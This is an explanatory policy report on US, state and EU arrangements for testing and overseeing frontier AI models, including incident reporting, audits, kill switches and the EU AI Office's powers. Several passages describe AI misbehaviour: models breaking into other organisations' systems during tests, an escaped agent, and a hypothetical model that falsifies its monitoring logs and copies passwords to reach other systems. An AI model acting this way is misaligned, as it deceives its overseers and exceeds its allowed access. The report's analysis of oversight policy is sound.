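In the week after Trump signed the order, administration officials told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while they put the order into effect. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article in the Hindustan Times. The centre continued testing models internally.

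Officials disagreed about the reason. Some thought Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over testing. These officials resented that the order seemed to give a new group work the centre was already doing. A national security memorandum from the same week also left the centre out of its section on AI threats and named security officials instead.

OpenAI argued for giving the centre more money and responsibility. It may simply have valued the centre's expertise, but it also had a commercial reason to prefer technicians it knew over security officials who might delay a launch. Sacks worried that overzealous testing would slow companies down, whoever ran it.

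The halt was not complete. The centre's web page lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released on 16 June, after the order to stop. In July the centre and AISI also published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, another Chinese model. Officials may have made an exception for foreign products, which would suit the centre's task of comparing them with American ones. If so, the public would hear from the government about the weaknesses of Chinese models, but would have to rely on the companies, or on AISI, to learn about the American models that most Americans use.

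In August, members of Congress began to ask about the halt. The framework was finished by then, so one reason for a temporary pause no longer applied. In November, the Associated Press reported that the centre was still not publishing its research. The news agency contrasted this with car safety, where a federal agency crash-tests cars and publishes the results.

The centre still does some of its work in public. In October 2026, it and two security agencies issued a set of practices for AI incidents. Companies can choose whether to follow the centre's advice.

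### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

By September several developers had disclosed that their models had got into other organisations' systems during tests, and the White House turned to the companies' own controls. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control:

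- The company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, in training and in use, and makes sure that they do not hack into systems unintentionally.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
- An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

Large banks organise their risk controls in much the same way, but a government supervisor can also inspect a bank and order changes. The accord provides for no such supervisor and creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

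The two-page text had few details and set no deadlines before December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to set up the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have their board committees meet by then. It should be fairly easy to see whether a company has hired an auditor, but harder to find out whether the auditor was allowed to see anything important, since the company pays the auditor and controls access.

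This leaves the centre's role unclear. Logan Koepke, of the technology nonprofit Upturn, asked, in comments to the Associated Press, what government testing was for if the largest companies were going to evaluate themselves or hire somebody to do it. One answer is that the government knows things private auditors do not, especially about weapons. The centre could also test the auditors by checking whether they find flaws that its own staff already know about. The administration has not said how it will monitor whether the companies keep their promises.

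On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its three vice chairs come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office, so the Commerce Department is not represented in its leadership. The force has 120 days to report on topics including the risks of AI and standards for advanced models.

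Trump's Super Intelligence Force may lead to a new legal requirement, though as a task force it can only make recommendations. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* cites reports that its charter raises the question of whether AI companies should have a legal duty to tell the government about breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards. Such a duty would make some voluntary incident reporting mandatory, which Byrne's committee also wants in Britain. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, criticised the task force for lacking a lasting strategy backed by congressional authority.

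### Reporting to the White House

In October The Information, a technology news site, reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who heads the Office of Science and Technology Policy. According to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a Reuters summary, Lutnick had invited both men six months earlier to help manage the centre. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

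The Associated Press described a looser arrangement in November, citing two former officials who said the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both accounts rely on anonymous sources and may describe different stages of the same plan. In both, the White House wanted the centre's senior people closer to it.

Critics fear that political staff will change or suppress findings that embarrass the technology industry. For instance, if a test showed that a popular American model gave good advice on making a nerve agent, an adviser worried about share prices or China might prefer to keep the result secret. The official who now reportedly supervises the testers was among those who told them to stop publishing.

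Supporters of the move expect it to bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. They have a reasonable argument from the events of June, when the centre tested an Anthropic model days before the government restricted the model, but the people who made that decision worked elsewhere. Those people would find it harder to overlook an official who worked near them than one at a standards agency.

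The centre had little independence to lose in the move, because the White House had already removed its director, taken down its announcement and stopped its reports while it was under the Commerce Department. The move may well give the testers more influence inside government. It is probably a loss for everyone outside government, because a White House adviser's advice normally stays private, and publishing results was one of the few things the centre could do about a dangerous model without anyone else's cooperation.

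An informal arrangement also makes it hard to tell who is responsible. If a report on an American model never appears, Congress can ask Raman about it, but he may not have made the decision.

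## US federal bills and state laws on frontier AI

No act of Congress requires the US centre to exist, so a commerce secretary could close it. Several bills would change this, but by early December 2026 none had become law. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require the largest developers to publish safety plans, and these laws do not depend on the centre.

### What the bills would give the centre

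In 2024, senators from both parties introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act, an early attempt to write what was then the US AI Safety Institute into law. The institute would be a part of NIST that ran tests and helped develop voluntary standards. The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill that July, but the full Senate never voted on it, and it lapsed at the end of that Congress.

In June 2026 US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. They later split it into separate bills so that eight committees would not have to work on the same one. The three texts below treat the centre very differently.

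| | AI Security and Innovation Act | Great American AI Act (draft) | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence in law | Yes, within NIST, for five years | Yes, within the Commerce Department, for three years | Does not mention the centre |
| Money | Up to $20 million a year | Up to $100 million a year, plus fees | No sum |
| Tasks | Testing, research and support for voluntary standards | The same, plus licensing and supervising private auditors | None for the centre; a new under secretary supervises auditors |
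| Authority over developers | None | Can require extra audits and see full audit reports | None for the centre; the commerce secretary can suspend a model |

The House Science Committee approved the *AI Security and Innovation Act* in June 2026. The text dated 16 June (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would mostly write the centre's present work into law. Companies could sign voluntary agreements for classified and unclassified tests, and the director would have 180 days to define which systems count as frontier systems. The bill "does not confer upon the Director any regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority".

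It would still help with some of the centre's recent problems. The director would have the right to join any White House process on AI policy, which might have prevented the centre's exclusion from the executive order of June 2026. The director could also publish evaluations but would not have to, so a White House that disliked a report could still press the director to keep it private.

The $20 million would double the centre's regular budget but still leave it with about a quarter of what AISI gets. The $20 million is also an upper limit, because Congress would have to provide the money in a separate spending law.

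The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) was more ambitious. It authorised $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029, slightly more than AISI's estimated budget, and let the centre charge fees to auditors and large developers. In return, it gave the centre 27 duties, which ranged from testing foreign models, a task close to its present work, to listing occupations that need AI training, which is rather far from it.

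The draft would also have given the centre its first real authority over companies. The director "may require a large frontier developer to obtain an ad hoc audit and assessment", for instance after an accident. The centre could ask for the full audit report and the evidence behind it, and a company that refused to hire an auditor could be fined up to $1 million a day. However, the draft would not have given the centre a right to test the model or delay its release.

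If a company gives the centre information, both texts bar any government body from using it to regulate the company's related activities. This should make companies more candid, for the reasons the Tony Blair Institute gave for keeping AISI separate from a regulator. But if the centre found a serious danger in a model that a company had lent it, the company's lawyers could argue that regulators may not act on the finding.

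#### The FRONTIER Act

The draft's safety rules moved into the FRONTIER Act, which six members from both parties introduced on 23 July, according to LegiScan's legislative record, *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The members had made large changes to the draft. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) assigns the centre director's powers under the draft to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security, whom the commerce secretary appoints.

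The FRONTIER Act applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and gives them more duties as they grow.

- Every frontier developer has to publish a report on each new model and tell the under secretary about a critical safety incident within 72 hours. The draft had allowed 15 days.
- A large developer also has to publish a safety framework, register with the department and pay for a yearly audit of whether it follows the framework. "Large" means that over the past three years it took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI.
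- A very large developer also has to hire a licensed auditor to judge whether the framework is good enough. The thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending over the same period.

Counting spending means the rules cover a company that has raised billions from investors but sold almost nothing. The draft counted only revenue, so such a company could have trained one of the world's most capable models and avoided most of the rules.

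The FRONTIER Act doesn't abolish the centre or stop the secretary from moving it under the new official. If Congress also passed the AI Security and Innovation Act, testing and enforcement would be in separate bodies, much as in the plan of Byrne's committee in Britain. But the FRONTIER Act authorises no money to staff the new office.

*FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026), a statement from the advocacy group ARI, called the bill better than the earlier draft but did not endorse it as written.

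### How an independent verification organization would work

The licensed auditors are called independent verification organizations. An ordinary audit checks whether a company did what it promised, and a company can pass by promising very little. A verification organization also judges whether the promises are adequate. Under the FRONTIER Act it would work like this:

1. **Licence.** An organisation sends the under secretary a plan that explains its tests, its staff's qualifications and how it would get a developer to correct faults. It must show that it is independent of the AI industry.
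2. **Hiring.** A very large developer chooses a licensed organisation and hires it. The bill does not set a price or provide public money, so the developer would pay.
3. **Access.** The organisation can see unredacted records, question staff and examine systems, including models that the company uses only internally. The developer may set reasonable security rules, and the report has to mention any serious limits on access.
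4. **Report.** At least every six months, the organisation sends its findings to the under secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot soften them first.
5. **Response.** The developer has 14 days to explain what it will do about any faults. The organisation then has seven days to give its opinion on whether that is enough.
6. **Publication.** Within 30 days of getting the report, the developer publishes a summary and a version without trade secrets or dangerous details. It also sends the under secretary its response and the organisation's opinion.

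In the draft, the centre's director would have issued the licences. The threshold was $500 million in revenue in the previous year, so many more companies would have needed an auditor. Cybersecurity Dive quotes the sponsors' summary of the draft, in which the auditors would "report their audits to CAISI".

#### What follows from a bad report

A bad report does not by itself stop a release. The bill fines a developer that fails to hire an organisation, denies it access or does not respond to its report, but not one that responds on time and declines to follow the advice. The under secretary could fill this gap through the regulations the bill calls for on when corrective action becomes compulsory, but a lenient under secretary might write weak ones.

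If the organisation finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary, who can suspend the model. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that certain kinds of conduct by a model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Such conduct includes helping to build a biological weapon and carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight.

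Below that level, the organisation has to decide whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That is partly a political judgement, of the kind Byrne's committee wanted ministers to make in Britain. The bill leaves it to private firms, although the under secretary would have to approve their methods.

An auditor that depends on its client's fees may also be tempted to be lenient. Credit rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own products. To discourage this, the bill sets rules on conflicts of interest and revokes an auditor's licence if a model it has verified turns out to be inadequately protected, unless the auditor had reported the fault and recommended a suitable remedy.

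This threat might lead a cautious organisation to protect itself by listing every conceivable fault, which would make it hard for the under secretary to find the few that mattered. Victims of a catastrophe could sue the organisation only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, so it would have little to lose except its licence. Without some protection, few firms would take the work, because one lawsuit could bankrupt them.

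Nobody knows whether enough qualified organisations would apply. Many of the people who can test a frontier model well have worked for a frontier developer. Under the bill, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, would report each year on the size and independence of the market for such testing.

### Emergency orders and kill switches

The FRONTIER Act's strongest power would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. Byrne's committee wanted a British regulator to have a similar power.

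If the secretary believes a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, a provisional order can stop it for up to 45 days. The developer normally gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem beforehand. It can ask for a hearing within ten days, and the secretary must rule within 30 days of the request. A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it with fresh findings. The penalty for breaking an order is up to $10 million a day, and people who do so wilfully can go to prison for up to ten years.

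The secretary must consult the under secretary but can ignore the advice. Developers have some protection, since the secretary must give written reasons for a final order, publish it and notify Congress, and the developer can challenge the order in court.

Another clause makes these orders "the exclusive means" by which anyone in the federal government, including the president, may restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Howard Lutnick imposed export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June without published criteria, and this clause might have forced the Commerce Department to justify the controls. But the government described its concern as national security, and a future administration could do the same and argue that the clause did not apply.

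Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, on 23 July, the same day as the FRONTIER Act. The bill would require companies developing advanced AI systems to maintain ways of suspending them or shutting them down, which could include cutting off users, according to *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), a guide to the bills from the Florida public broadcaster WLRN.

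The two bills would complement each other, because an order to suspend a model achieves little if the company has sold copies to customers who run them on their own computers and has kept no way to switch them off. A kill switch would be much less useful for open-weight models, because the people who download them can usually remove it.

WLRN also lists the Stop Rogue AI Act, which two members of Congress announced in September after the attack on Hugging Face. Under the bill, NIST, the centre's parent agency, would work out how organisations can track and control AI agents. This would be new work for NIST, but it would again produce guidelines.

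### After the midterm elections

Any of these bills that has not become law when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to start again in the next one. By mid-September, the bills that the House Science Committee approved had not reached the House floor, and the FRONTIER Act was still with the Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena (2026) reported at the time, in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that Obernolte wanted a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and thought the bills could then be combined into one for a vote in December.

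Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in the elections on 3 November, with at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). They therefore have little reason to accept a compromise in December that they could improve in January.

Trahan has begun to rewrite the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. According to Lau and colleagues, who cite Politico, the new version would leave stricter state laws in place and expand incident reporting. It would also require disclosure and audits when a company uses AI systems to help build new models with little human involvement, a process known as recursive self-improvement.

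| Bill | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Future of AI Innovation Act | The 2024 version lapsed without a vote in the full Senate |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Approved by the House Science Committee in June; needs votes in both chambers |
| Great American AI Act | A discussion draft, since split into separate bills |
| FRONTIER Act | In committee while Trahan rewrites it |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced in July; not yet law |

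Even with a Democratic majority, most bills would need at least four Republican votes to reach the 60 required in the Senate. Donald Trump could veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers, or 290 votes in a full House. In September Trump called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax", though he signed the accord with six companies that month.

Some Republicans are likely to help. In November, more than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with Moran as one of its three chairs. A small bill that establishes the centre in law would probably be the easiest to pass, because it gives companies no new duties. It would also change the centre's dealings with them the least.

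### The three state laws

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties fall on those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. These larger developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

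California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert the authorities within 24 hours. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law does not require an outside audit.

The definition of an incident is quite narrow. It covers theft of a model's weights or loss of control of the model only if this causes death or bodily injury. It can cover a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring even if nobody is injured, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI could have argued that the rule on loss of control did not apply. The FRONTIER Act would count loss of control and theft of the weights even when nobody is hurt.

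New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In its final form it resembles California's law, with the same $500 million threshold, but developers have only 72 hours to report an incident. The reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which normally supervises banks and insurers. The Paypers, a payments news site, reported in November 2026 that the state had already opened registration for large developers. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

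Illinois passed SB 315 in July 2026, and it takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster described it that month as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028. Until then, state officials mostly have to rely on developers' own accounts of their compliance, or on employees who report violations.

The federal centre has almost no role in this system. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they take national and international standards into account. These could include NIST guidance, but developers can decide how much of it to follow. California may also accept a federal incident-reporting scheme in place of its own if the federal rules are at least as strict, but no such scheme exists yet. None of the three laws requires developers to submit their models to the centre for testing.

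### An incident in January 2027

Suppose a developer had $600 million in revenue in 2026, has trained a model above the computing threshold, and does business in all three states. It uses the model internally to write software. At 9 a.m. on Monday 11 January 2027, an engineer discovers that the model has been falsifying the logs that staff use to monitor it and has copied passwords that would let it into other systems. The model did this during ordinary work, when nobody was testing it for deception. The company concludes the same morning that the model has become materially more dangerous.

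The company has to report to the office in New York's Department of Financial Services by 9 a.m. on Thursday 14 January, and to California's Office of Emergency Services by 26 January. It would probably report to Illinois at the same time as New York, since SB 315 will also be in force by then. If the model had used the passwords to get into a hospital's systems and put patients in immediate danger, California's 24-hour rule would require the company to alert the authorities there by Tuesday morning.

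If a model deceived its developer, the state department that supervises insurers would know within three days, but it would not have to tell the federal centre. California may pass incident reports to the federal government but does not have to. The centre might also hear from the company itself, especially if the two had a voluntary agreement, or its staff might read about the case in a newspaper. The federal government's own specialists in testing AI could therefore be among the last to learn of the deception.

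Under the Great American AI Act draft, the company would have had to report to the centre's director within 15 days if the failure counted as a loss of control or a failure of its safety measures. It would also have needed a licensed auditor. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would have to report to the new under secretary within 72 hours. At $600 million a year, it would be far too small to need a verification organization, but it would need the simpler yearly audit if it had spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years.

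### Should federal law replace state law?

Under the US constitution, Congress can pass a law that displaces state laws on the same subject. This power, called preemption, has caused more argument than anything the bills would do for the centre.

The draft would have barred states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still have regulated how people use AI, for instance in hiring. Trahan's office told Saxena that the ban would also cover California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and parts of a law on labelling AI-generated content.

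The FRONTIER Act as introduced is narrower in subject but has no expiry date. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting, which cover most of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. States could still protect children from harmful AI systems and set rules for AI that their own agencies buy. It isn't entirely clear whether the word "new" exempts laws that states have already passed, and a court might have to decide.

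#### The case for one national rule

In a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Scott Peters, a Democratic sponsor, praised the bill for setting uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork". A developer releases the same model in every state, so fifty sets of rules on how to build it could conflict or add a lot of paperwork without making it safer. A company dealing with an escaped agent would also prefer to fill in one form instead of several.

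The federal government has advantages that a state cannot easily match. Its testers can use classified knowledge about weapons, and it can talk to allied governments about a dangerous model. There are also too few experts in frontier AI to staff one office well, let alone one in each state.

The patchwork is fairly small so far. The three laws are similar, and a company can use much the same safety framework for all of them. In the January example, the most obvious difficulty is having to send the report to several offices, which is inconvenient but gives the company little reason to stop developing AI. The argument against the patchwork would be stronger if twenty more states passed laws with different tests and thresholds.

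#### The case for letting states act

On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). They feared that technology companies would use the clause in court to challenge state laws it was not meant to cover. Their fear seems plausible, because developing a model and using it are hard to separate. For example, a state rule that a chatbot must not encourage suicide applies to the chatbot's use, but the company may have to retrain the model to comply.

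One of the signers was Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whose bill would have required safety plans and incident reports from large developers. The White House wrote to the state senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which had passed a House committee without dissent and then died in the Senate. Fiefia later beat a sitting senator in a primary by 39 percentage points. His case suggests that an administration can discourage state laws without preempting them, and that Republican voters do not necessarily punish politicians who propose them.

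In December 2025 the administration also issued an executive order telling the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states whose AI laws it considered too burdensome. By June this effort had stalled in the courts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The White House had thus asked the same department that would enforce the FRONTIER Act to put pressure on states with AI laws.

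There is good reason to be careful about giving the federal government sole responsibility for overseeing frontier AI. In 2026 the White House removed the centre's director after four days and stopped the centre from publishing assessments. A federal office with more legal power could be treated the same way, and if state laws no longer applied, nobody else would receive incident reports. The FRONTIER Act reduces this risk by letting state attorneys general receive the federal reports and sue developers who break the federal rules. However, states could not set stricter rules of their own in the areas the Act covers.

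The bill could also leave a gap between the end of state duties and the start of federal ones. The limit on state laws has no separate starting date, so it would presumably apply as soon as the president signed the bill. But the under secretary would have up to 180 days to set up a system for incident reports, and large developers would have at least a year to publish their frameworks. If Congress had passed the bill in December 2026 and courts had read the limit as covering existing laws, the company in the example might not have had to report to anyone in January, unless lives were in immediate danger. Congress could easily close the gap by keeping state duties in force until the federal ones begin.

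#### A federal minimum

Preemption divided people who otherwise wanted federal rules. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that two technology trade groups supported the draft, while the preemption clause drew scrutiny from consumer groups and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions. Lieu and the other leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft could not even serve as a basis for discussion. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026), other industry groups also opposed the draft.

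Trahan's rewrite would make the federal law a minimum. Broadband Breakfast reports that, according to a summary she issued on 19 November, more protective state laws would stand. The US minimum wage works this way, since a state can require employers to pay more than the federal rate but not less.

A federal minimum standard would keep Illinois's audits, which cover companies too small to need a verification organization under the federal bill. It would also give the federal government incident reports from developers in states that have no AI law. But it would not give companies the single set of rules they want, which is probably why Obernolte has not signed on. Congress could partly meet that demand by letting one federal report satisfy every state with a similar reporting rule, as California's law already allows, while leaving states free to require stronger safeguards.

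## The EU AI Office: evaluation backed by law

The European Union already has many of the powers that British and American legislators were still debating in December 2026. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, can test a developer's models without the developer's consent. The Commission can then restrict a model's sale or fine the company. These powers have applied only since 2 August 2026. By early December the Commission had sent developers many questions, but no compulsory test, formal proceeding or fine was publicly known.

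### What the AI Act requires of developers

Most of the EU AI Act is about uses of AI, such as software that ranks job applicants, but one chapter covers general-purpose models regardless of what people do with them. A model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, according to a Commission statement in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*.

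Every developer of such a model must write technical documentation and tell companies that build products on the model what it can and cannot do. Developers must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), an Arabic news report on the Act, sets out these duties and the stricter ones for models with systemic risk.

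Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in the stricter tier if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the first threshold. The developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks after the model reaches that threshold or the developer learns that it will, which can be long before launch. The Commission can also put a model below the threshold in the stricter tier if it is just as capable.

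The Commission's list of systemic risks, which McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks*, quotes, includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. Article 55 gives developers of these models four further duties:

- test the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses;
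- assess and reduce the systemic risks that come from developing, selling or using it;
- record serious incidents and report them to the authorities;
- protect the model and the computers that hold it from cyberattack.

A model does not need the Commission's approval before its release. As with income tax, providers assess their own compliance, and the Commission may check it later.

An open licence exempts some developers from part of the paperwork, but not those whose models have systemic risk. The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission cannot enforce them against models released before then until August 2027, according to PPC Land, a trade news site.

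### From a question to a fine

A case under the EU AI Act would normally begin with *Article 91*, which lets the European Commission request the documentation that developers have to keep and any other information it needs to check compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Before the request is sent, the AI Office may talk to the company in what the Act calls a structured dialogue.

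If the answers are not enough to judge compliance, the AI Office can test the model under Article 92, after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. It can also test a model in the stricter tier to investigate systemic risk, without waiting for unsatisfactory answers. The Commission can appoint outside experts to run the tests. It can demand access through an API, the interface other software uses to reach the model, or ask for the source code.

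The Commission defined access in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), procedural rules that took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can ask for the model's weights, access to the computers that run it, and everything the developer's own employees can see. The developer must remove restrictions that would seriously hinder the test. It may also have to switch off logs that would show it what the testers are doing, so that the test questions stay secret.

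AISI lacked information about Mythos 5's training when it investigated the July incident. The AI Office could require a developer to supply such information if the office needed it to check compliance.

Article 93 lets the Commission request that a developer comply with the basic duties, reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that ignores a request risks a fine. A developer can instead offer commitments during the structured dialogue, and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

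#### Blocking a model quickly

The procedural rules also let the Commission impose interim measures before it opens a formal proceeding. It can order a developer to keep a model off the market if the matter is urgent, serious damage is likely enough, and the developer appears to have broken the Act. Byrne's committee wants a British regulator to have a similar power to stop releases. The need for an apparent breach may not be much of an obstacle, since a developer that launched a very dangerous model with weak safeguards would probably have failed in its duty to reduce systemic risks.

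The legal basis for these orders may be a bigger problem. Articles 93 and 101 do not mention interim orders, and the Commission wrote the procedural rules itself, under a clause that lets it settle the detailed arrangements. A company whose launch was blocked by an interim order could ask the EU's Court of Justice whether a new way of blocking models counts as a detailed arrangement.

#### The maximum fine

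Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer that breaks the rules on general-purpose models, fails to answer a request properly, refuses access for an evaluation or ignores a requested measure. The developer must have acted intentionally or negligently. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, or €15 million if that turnover was below €500 million.

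For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine is therefore 3% of that, or $1.5 billion, which is only about eleven days of revenue. A fast-growing company might face less, because the maximum is based on the previous year's revenue. If it took in $20 billion last year and only recently began earning at a rate of $50 billion a year, the maximum is $600 million. Losing the European market could cost such a company much more than the fine.

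Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it preliminary findings. The developer then has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages. It can see the evidence, but normally only its outside lawyers and experts can see the confidential parts. The Court of Justice can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The Commission has five years from the offence to impose a fine. Each investigative step, such as a request for information, restarts this period, normally up to a limit of ten years. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Commission published a further draft in October that names six such steps. These long limits suit a careful investigation, but a frontier model may be out of date within a year.

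### The scientific panel's alerts

A panel of 60 scientists advises the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) names Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. The panel's members include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI. *Article 68* requires them to be independent of any company that provides AI.

The panel's main tool is the qualified alert, a formal warning that gives reasons. Under Article 90, the panel can issue one if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU, or that a model meets the conditions for the stricter tier. The second kind could be useful as training gets more efficient. If a company released a model that took slightly less than 10^25 operations to train but was as good at hacking as models above the threshold, the panel could alert the AI Office, and the Commission could then move the model into the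 stricter tier.

An alert can prompt an evaluation, but the AI Office does not have to carry one out. The panel cannot demand anything from a company itself and must ask the Commission to request any information it needs, under the procedure in Springlex's *Article 15 Request for assistance of the AI Office*. An alert would still put pressure on the Commission, which would have trouble explaining after an accident why it had ignored its own experts. No alert was public by early December.

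### The safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice

Article 55 sets out its duties in a few lines. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the EU published in July 2025, explains in much more detail how to fulfil them. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all developers of general-purpose models, while the safety and security chapter is for those whose models have systemic risk. A company that signs this chapter promises to do the following:

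1. Write a safety framework that says how it will judge risks and which risks it will accept, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy.
2. Assess each model for at least four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.
3. Bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find anyone qualified.
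4. Go ahead with a model only if it judges the remaining risks acceptable.
5. Protect the model's weights from thieves, including its own employees.
6. Send the AI Office a report on the model and its risks, normally by the day of release.
7. Report serious incidents. The first report is due within two days if critical infrastructure suffers serious disruption, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and fifteen days for other serious harm.

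The fourth promise is weaker than it sounds because each signatory decides what is acceptable. But it must write down its limits in advance and show them to the AI Office, so it cannot quietly relax them when a rival is about to launch. The sixth promise lets a signatory submit the report as late as launch day, which leaves the AI Office little time to object.

The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral. In 2025 xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta announced that it would not sign the Code.

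A company that signs the Code must still prove that it complies with the Act, but the AI Office can check its conduct against the Code. A company that has not signed has to show that its own methods are adequate, and the Commission has warned that such companies may receive more requests for information and access. The Commission also has to take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine, which would presumably help a company that had mostly kept them.

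### What the digital omnibus changed

The powers over general-purpose models began on schedule, even though the EU had just amended the Act. The amending law, known as the digital omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the powers did. According to the law firm Cooley, it postponed the rules on high-risk uses of AI. The official text marks the omnibus's changes, and none are in Articles 91 to 93 or Article 101.

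The omnibus gave the AI Office more to supervise. Under the amended Article 75, it alone enforces the Act for AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. It also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Exceptions include certain systems for police forces, banks and courts. A national authority that suspects a violation in a system the Office supervises can ask it to investigate, and the Office has four months to say whether it will. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* adds that the Office received new investigatory powers.

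This arrangement makes sense because a chatbot's behaviour depends on both the model and the filters around it, and the same officials can now examine both. Previously, a company might have had to deal with the AI Office about its model and a national authority about its chatbot. But the AI Office also has to handle complaints about many products that have little to do with catastrophic risk.

### What the Commission has done so far

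Before its powers began in August, the AI Office, much like AISI, depended on developers to offer access to their models. In May 2026 OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, The Decoder reported. The Commission had also met Anthropic four or five times but had not yet discussed access to its models, according to Reuters' *EU Commission in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over AI models* (2026). Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said that once the powers began, "we will ensure to receive, if needed, (Mythos) access", according to IAPP. Anthropic later offered ENISA access without being ordered to.

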